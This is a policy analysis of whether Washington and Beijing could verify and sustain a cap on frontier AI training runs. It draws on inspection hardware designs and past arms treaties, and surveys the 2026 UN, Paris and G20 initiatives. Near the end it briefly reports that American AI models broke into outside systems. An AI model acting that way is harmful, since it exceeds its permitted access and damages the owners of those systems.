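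*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) agrees that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but argues that limits on developing superintelligence could work even if the dilemma remained. Its argument fits a high cap better than a low one, because few civilian projects keep 29,000 chips training for months, while many companies and universities have a use for 290.

If a commercial data center in Virginia rented some of its chips to the Pentagon, Chinese inspectors who walked through it would learn where the backup generators and main network cables were, which would help a saboteur. Sensors that measured power use could show a surge in military work days before an operation. A full register of chip locations would also serve as a list of targets.

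American inspectors in China would pose similar risks. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, China would have even more to lose, because its government keeps more of the country's affairs secret, so each visit would reveal more. A military base would also be the safest place to hide a forbidden run, because either government would be least willing to let inspectors in there.

### Designs meant to protect secrets

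Coe and Vaynman note that inspection is less risky when a site holds few other secrets, so governments could build new AI data centers away from sensitive military sites. They would still have to decide how to treat the armed forces' own chips. If they exempted a base with 2,000 H100s, it could complete a run of 10^24 operations in about two weeks, but a run of 10^26 would take four years. A modest military exemption would therefore defeat a low cap on the size of runs but not a high one.

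*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes inspecting only the largest clusters, partly to protect trade secrets. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets. Belfield's approach would spare most businesses from inspection, but it too suits only a high cap.

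Cankaya and colleagues try to keep the content of a data center's work secret while holding its operator to account. A device on every cable between the data center and the outside world would compute a hash of all the data that passed. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data but does not reveal what the data are. The foreign inspectors would receive only the hashes and could later pick some at random. The operator would then have to produce the matching data inside a secure facility that checked the data without showing them to anyone.

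The device is meant to work without any processor that both countries have to trust. An optical splitter would send the operator a copy of everything the inspectors received, so the operator could confirm that only hashes were leaving. The device would also rewrite spare fields in the network traffic and even out its timing, so that the operator could not use either to smuggle out results. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration version would take a small team of engineers a few months.

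This is a promising answer to the fear of stolen secrets. The device would make it hard to send the results of a forbidden run out through the cables, but it would not stop the run, and an employee could carry a finished model out on portable drives. The design therefore assumes that inspectors are physically monitoring the site, which is the part most likely to cause a dispute if the data center has military customers. The volume of hashes might also show when those customers were busy.

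Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, argue that tamper-resistant devices attached to chips could make the oversight Washington already applies to chip exports less intrusive and let other countries share in it. But each government would have to be sure that the other had not put a backdoor in the device. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programs and attempts by outsiders to defeat the equipment. Before agreeing on any cap, Washington and Beijing could each offer one commercial data center with no military customers for such a trial and let the other side's engineers try to cheat.

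None of these designs helps much when inspectors suspect a secret site on a military base. Earlier treaties dealt with similar worries by restricting where inspectors could go and for how long. For a suspected run of 10^26 operations, inspectors might not have to go inside, because they could measure the electricity entering the base and look for generators and cooling equipment from the fence. A base that used much less than 29 megawatts could not finish such a run in 100 days. A run of 10^24 operations would add only 0.29 megawatts, which the base's ordinary use could easily hide.

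## Whether a binding agreement could be reached and would last

Rival governments have let in each other's inspectors and limited weapons they considered vital, but they have also cheated, withdrawn from treaties or let them lapse. People debating whether Washington and Beijing could do better with AI usually cite four earlier agreements.

### Battleships, germs, missiles and bombs

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy mostly stopped building battleships for ten years and fixed the size of their battle fleets. Japan could keep three tons of battleship for every five that the Americans or the British kept. It accepted a smaller fleet partly because the Americans and the British promised not to build new fortified bases in the western Pacific. The limits held for over a decade because the governments wanted to save money and could not hide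 battleships from each other. They competed instead in building cruisers, whose numbers the treaty did not limit. By the 1930s Japan's leaders resented the ratio and were expanding by force in China, and in December 1934 they gave the required two years' notice of leaving.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons completely but provides no inspectors. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded a secret weapons program, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, deaths that Soviet officials blamed on bad meat. Russia admitted the program in 1992, after a defector had described it to Britain.

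American and Soviet leaders began limiting missiles in 1972. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, they gave up nationwide missile defenses, which neither country had mastered. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the two countries eliminated a whole class of missiles, destroying 2,692 of them, and for 13 years each kept inspectors at the gate of one of the other's missile plants. These treaties lasted for decades because both sides could count missiles and each kept thousands of warheads, so a few hidden missiles would have changed little. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 because it wanted missile defenses. It left the INF Treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of deploying a forbidden missile and complaining that China, which had never joined, could build as many as it liked. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear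 weapons, expired in February 2026.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 allows five countries to have nuclear weapons. All other members promise not to build them, in return for help with civilian nuclear power and a pledge by the five to work toward disarmament. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but only nine have it today. The treaty has held mostly because its members feel safer if their neighbors have no bomb either, and because American allies could rely on American weapons. It failed with Iraq, which ran a secret program while inspectors visited its declared sites, and with North Korea, which left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

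| Agreement | How AI is similar | How AI differs |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Large data centers are hard to hide, and developers can switch to methods that a cap does not cover | A better algorithm can make a model stronger without any more chips |
| Biological Weapons Convention | The same laboratories can do permitted and forbidden work | Frontier training needs many chips, which inspectors could trace |
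| US-Soviet missile treaties | Two rivals own most of what an agreement would limit | Private companies build AI for civilian customers, and one hidden model might give a decisive lead |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | The leading powers could control a scarce input, chips instead of uranium | The two strongest countries would have to limit themselves, and anyone can copy a model |

The ABM Treaty is probably the closest parallel to a cap on frontier models, because two rivals agreed to leave a promising technology mostly undeveloped. It lasted thirty years, but missile defense was expensive, of doubtful value and useless to consumers, so neither government gave up much by waiting. AI is already valuable to both countries, which makes a similar agreement harder to reach and more tempting to break.

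### The case for talking and signing nothing

A week before the May 2026 summit, the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favors free markets, used two of these treaties to argue against any binding limit on AI. In *AI Dialogue with China*, it welcomes regular talks, voluntary norms and crisis channels, but objects to letting the talks "drift" into enforceable limits. By the time Japan left the naval treaty, its rivals had spent years planning their fleets around the treaty's limits. The Soviet Union signed the germ weapons ban, then cheated in secret while others complied. In both cases, R Street argues, compliance was hard to check and countries lost little by defecting. It thinks the problem is worse for AI because an honest research program looks the same as one that violates a treaty, and there is "no equivalent of naval tonnage in the AI domain."

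Supporters of a treaty can fairly point out that Japan's exit from the naval treaties was public and slow to take effect. Its first battleship beyond the old limits, the Yamato, entered service in December 1941, five years after the limits lapsed. By 1934 the United States had not built all the carriers and smaller warships the treaties allowed, so Congress had restrained that part of the fleet more than the treaties had.

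The Soviet germ weapons program shows the risk of a treaty without inspections, but it is weaker evidence against a cap with chip registers and resident inspectors. The United States had also given up its own germ weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed, because President Richard Nixon's advisers thought they had little military value. Compliance was therefore a smaller sacrifice for Washington than R Street implies.

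Training compute is roughly equivalent to tonnage. It measures capability imperfectly, and less accurately each year, but tonnage was also imperfect because it ignored the quality of a ship's guns and crew. R Street's point about verification is strongest against a low cap, because inspectors would have a fair chance of finding a hidden training run of 10^26 operations but very little chance of finding one of 10^24.

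R Street also considers only what the United States would lose by holding back. Japan got the battleships it wanted, but a country that secretly builds an AI system it cannot control may harm itself as much as its rival, in which case defection brings no advantage. The strength of this objection depends on how likely loss of control is, which R Street does not discuss.

American companies would face limits even if the United States refused to sign anything. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models and got nothing from China in return. If the United States is going to restrain its developers anyway, it has a reason to ask China to restrain its own.

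### Approval in Washington

A treaty needs the votes of two thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all attend. The Senate approved the INF Treaty by 93 votes to 5 in 1988 and New START by 71 to 26 in 2010. In 1999 it rejected a complete ban on nuclear tests, which won 48 votes. Any AI treaty that China would sign would probably let China narrow the US lead in AI, or at least stop that lead from growing, and 34 senators could block the treaty for that reason alone.

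A president can avoid the two-thirds Senate vote required for a treaty by making an executive agreement, either alone or with the approval of simple majorities in both houses of Congress. Nixon got congressional approval in 1972 for a five-year limit on missile launchers. A 1961 law restricts what a president can agree to alone, because it forbids the government to limit American armaments in a "militarily significant manner" without a treaty or an act of Congress. Lawyers could dispute at length whether a commercial AI model is an armament under this law.

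Beijing has seen that an agreement made without Congress may not outlast the president who makes it. China helped negotiate the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which President Barack Obama treated as a political commitment. Trump abandoned it in 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its nuclear limits.

Congress would probably have to act in any case, since a cap would need a domestic law that forbids companies to exceed it and gives foreign inspectors access to their facilities. After the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, Congress took another 18 months to pass the law implementing it. That law lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. If an AI law had the same clause, and China copied it, each government could keep inspectors out of the military bases they would most want to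 inspect.

Neither government has an agency ready to carry out a cap. Asia Society suggests the State Department's arms control bureau as the natural choice to handle that part of the talks, but doubts that an arms control framework can work for the testing and release of commercial models, because so much money is at stake.

A treaty that the Senate approves before Trump's term ends in January 2029 therefore looks very unlikely. A limited agreement with a high cap and a term of two or three years, approved by majority votes in Congress, is easier to imagine. Trump would still have to want it, and his statements in Shenzhen fall well short of showing that he does.

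### Leaving

Arms treaties normally let members leave. The ABM Treaty required six months' notice, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three. American presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking the Senate, and a Chinese leader faces even fewer obstacles at home. When Jimmy Carter ended the defense treaty with Taiwan as part of recognizing Beijing, several members of Congress sued. The Supreme Court dismissed the case in 1979 without deciding who has the power to withdraw.

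Leaving an AI cap would be much more dangerous than leaving the naval treaty was, because a country would already have working chips that it could switch to training. A country with a million chips like the H100 serving ordinary customers could complete a training run of 10^26 operations about three days after its notice expired, if it could run the chips together efficiently. Its rival would know the date and could do the same, so the end of the treaty might start a faster and more dangerous race than the one it interrupted.

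A longer notice period would give diplomats time to save the agreement, but a government determined to leave might ignore it. Rules that keep chips in separate clusters with slow connections would help more, since rebuilding a large cluster takes months and inspectors could see it happening.

### China's record

China has a mixed record on keeping agreements. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention at the start and has accepted hundreds of inspections of its chemical industry. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, after denouncing it for years as discriminatory. Three years later a Chinese state company sold parts for uranium enrichment to a Pakistani nuclear laboratory that was closed to inspectors. Under American pressure, Beijing promised in 1996 not to help such facilities again.

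In 2015 Xi and Obama agreed that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. Such Chinese intrusions fell for a while, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. In 2016 an international tribunal under a convention that China had ratified ruled against many of China's claims in the South China Sea. Beijing declared the ruling void.

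A case involving factories may be the most relevant to AI. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas that destroys the ozone layer, had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Beijing may not have approved the violation, but once outsiders could measure the emissions from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan, it cracked down on illegal producers and the emissions fell sharply.

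China seems to comply best when outsiders can measure what it does and when its territory and core security are not at stake. Outsiders could measure compliance with a cap on AI only for large training runs, and the second condition would not hold if Chinese leaders came to see AI as decisive in a war over Taiwan. Beijing could also question Washington's reliability, since the United States left three major arms agreements between 2018 and 2020, including the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed observation flights.

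### Punishing a great power

No court or council could force either country to comply, so each would have to deter the other from breaking the agreement by itself. Both have vetoes in the UN Security Council, so the Council could not punish either one even if every other member wanted to.

The United States once got the Soviet Union to reverse an arms control violation. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. Moscow said it was for tracking objects in space. Washington made clear that it would not conclude a new treaty on long-range weapons until the radar was gone. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation, and the Soviets then took the radar down.

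That took six years, and the delay did little harm because the radar never became operational. A forbidden model could be finished within months, so penalties for breaking an AI cap would have to be agreed in advance and take effect almost at once. The obvious penalty is to let the other side train beyond the cap too, but that would add to the danger the cap is meant to prevent. Suspending chip deliveries or raising tariffs would be safer, though a government that expected to gain a decisive lead might accept both.

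### Countries and companies outside the deal

A treaty between two countries can also fail because of a third. China denounced the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, exploded its first bomb the next year and kept testing above ground until 1980. The superpowers could tolerate this because their lead was so large. A lead in AI may protect the United States and China much less, because a company elsewhere can start from an open-weight model and published research.

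An essay in China Focus argues that a rule is feasible now because there are so few developers. About two dozen laboratories across the two countries have the frontier chips and models, and each government can summon their chief executives by name. By contrast, the essay says, the trade that Washington tried to redirect with tariffs involved 50,000 exporters, who found ways around the rules. It predicts that the opportunity will shrink as laboratories sell into other markets and open models spread.

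The contrast is a good argument for acting early, but the essay counts only the organizations at the frontier today. A cap would also have to stop those that could reach today's frontier in three years, when the same training might take a small fraction of the computing power. Exporters evaded tariffs because it was profitable, and a laboratory facing a cap would have at least as strong a motive to move researchers or chips to a country that had not signed.

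The two powers could control much of this through the chip supply, as nuclear exporters do with reactors and fuel, by refusing advanced chips to any country that stayed out. They would also have to offer members something, such as a guaranteed supply of computing for hospitals, universities and businesses in countries that accepted monitoring, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty promises civilian nuclear technology. Without such an offer, China would be abandoning its complaint about AI as an exclusive game.

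### The global initiatives of 2026

Other governments tried in the autumn to write rules that would cover both powers. AI came up in 128 of the 194 national statements at the UN General Assembly in September, up from five statements four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Finland's president published on September 21, asks UN members to explore a new institution that would set standards, "enable verification" and convene governments when a model crossed a capability threshold. Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission signed it, but no American or Chinese leader did.

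Two days later the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Kratsios told the council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance," a concern similar to R Street's about talks with China. He also said that fast progress was no reason to pause, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for more international cooperation that gives equal weight to development and security. Russia's representative wanted each country to decide its own controls. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's new scientific panel on AI, made a more modest request for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them (summarized in Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)).

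On November 23 UN Secretary-General António Guterres went further, urging countries at a summit in Barbados to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that two new UN bodies could help: a scientific panel that gives every country the same evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which gives them all a voice, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports. Neither body can issue binding orders. A year is also very short for negotiating an international agreement. Ireland first proposed a ban on the spread of nuclear weapons at the UN in 1958, and the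 treaty opened for signature ten years later.

Many countries at the Barbados summit wanted access to AI as much as protection from it. Participants proposed shared regional pools of chips to give every country a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Countries outside a US-China deal could be offered pools like these, with monitoring.

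The Paris Call of November 9 is more specific and has fewer members. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including Britain, France and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Neither the United States nor China signed, nor did any Chinese developer. The companies promise mechanisms to shut down their models, "including during training and internal use." This goes beyond American and Chinese rules, which mostly apply when a model is about to reach users. But the declaration requires outside evaluation only "where appropriate" and sets no penalty for companies that break their promises. The French safety group CeSIA said it lacks enforcement power, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. The US arrangement is no stricter. In September, Trump had technology executives sign an agreement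 that The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes as mainly about self-regulation.

Britain's plan has the advantage of working through the G20, which includes both powers. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to agree a "Manchester Compact" on human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). He has offered Britain as an "honest broker" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). Beijing may doubt that, since Britain is a close American ally and learned about the newly found weaknesses in encryption from Washington. Britain has also decided to seek international agreement before passing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement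 on AI regulation* (2026), so it will be asking others to accept safeguards it has not yet put into a dedicated law at home.

The United States is the larger obstacle. In September it asked G20 members not to create new institutions for governing AI. Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026) points out that the G20 cannot compel anybody, but governments cite its agreed language when they act at home. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek report based on Politico, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable among the difficulties. A statement of principles is still possible. The G20 endorsed non-binding principles for AI in 2019, at a summit that Trump and Xi both attended.

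None of these initiatives can bind the two powers, but they could make a later agreement quicker to write. Ireland could not stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted its resolution against it in 1961, and the two superpowers later built a treaty around the same idea. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, eleven years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it already had trained inspectors when the treaty required inspections. An agreed classification of incidents, or a technical body that both countries trusted to check measurements, would help in the same way. A general statement in favor of human control would add little, because Washington and Beijing have already made one.

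### From hotlines to treaties

People who favor narrow steps hope these will lead to binding agreements, and the history of the early 1960s seems to support that hope. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline in June 1963 and signed the ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water that August. Treaties on outer space, proliferation and missiles followed within nine years.

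The hotline cannot have started this process, because test-ban negotiations had begun in 1958. The Cuban missile crisis gave both leaders a reason to want a hotline and a test ban. R Street is therefore right that the hotline was valuable for communication, not for producing treaties. Washington and Beijing have had telephone links since 1998, but these have not led to limits on any weapon.

The test ban shows how a partial agreement can take the place of a fuller one. The negotiators left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. The Americans wanted at least seven a year, and the Soviets offered three. To win his generals' support, Kennedy promised a vigorous underground testing program. Fallout declined and public protest faded, but the United States conducted more tests after the treaty than before it. Governments did not finish negotiating a complete ban until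 1996, and it has still not entered into force.

The missile treaties offer better evidence for building an agreement in steps. The United States set up an inspection agency for the INF Treaty, and the same agency later inspected Soviet and Russian sites under START. Its staff already knew how to conduct an inspection and settle disputes about what they could see, and they could use procedures developed under the INF Treaty.

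By that standard, a hotline alone would do little to prepare for a cap on AI. An incident channel would do somewhat more if officials used it to agree on definitions and kept a record of past cases. Trials of inspection equipment in commercial data centers would help most, but neither government has proposed them. The dialogue might satisfy demands for action and so reduce pressure for a cap, as the test ban did, but there is little such pressure in Washington or Beijing so far.

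### What has changed governments' minds

Frightening events pushed governments toward arms control several times during the Cold War. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, and the protests that followed helped make a test ban a political issue. The Cuban missile crisis led Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to agree to a test ban.

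The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and Soviet officials admitted it only after Swedish monitors had detected the radiation. Five months later, governments adopted a convention that requires countries to notify others of nuclear accidents that could affect them. The convention is the closest precedent for making the AI incident channel binding, but it does not limit how many reactors a country may build.

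Fear of nuclear war was rarely enough by itself to produce an agreement. Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs that he was surprised to learn, in his third year as president, how many Soviet leaders feared an American attack. But the INF Treaty came only after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985 with a failing economy and a willingness to accept inspections that Moscow had long rejected as spying. Beijing's current position could also change. Other near-disasters had no effect because hardly anyone heard of them. For example, the 1983 false alarm that Stanislav Petrov judged correctly became widely known only in the 1990s.

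Asia Society does not expect any single event in AI to focus minds the way the first atomic explosion did. So far, the incidents of 2026 fit that view. After American models broke into outside systems, Washington proposed an alert channel and Trump began to talk about minimum guardrails, but neither government moved toward a cap.

A worse event could also push the two countries apart. Covid-19 harmed both, but they traded accusations about its origin and did very little joint work on preventing the next pandemic. Much would depend on which country's model caused the damage and how quickly that country's government admitted it. If a Chinese model disabled American hospitals and Beijing denied responsibility, US senators would be more likely to vote for sanctions than for a treaty.
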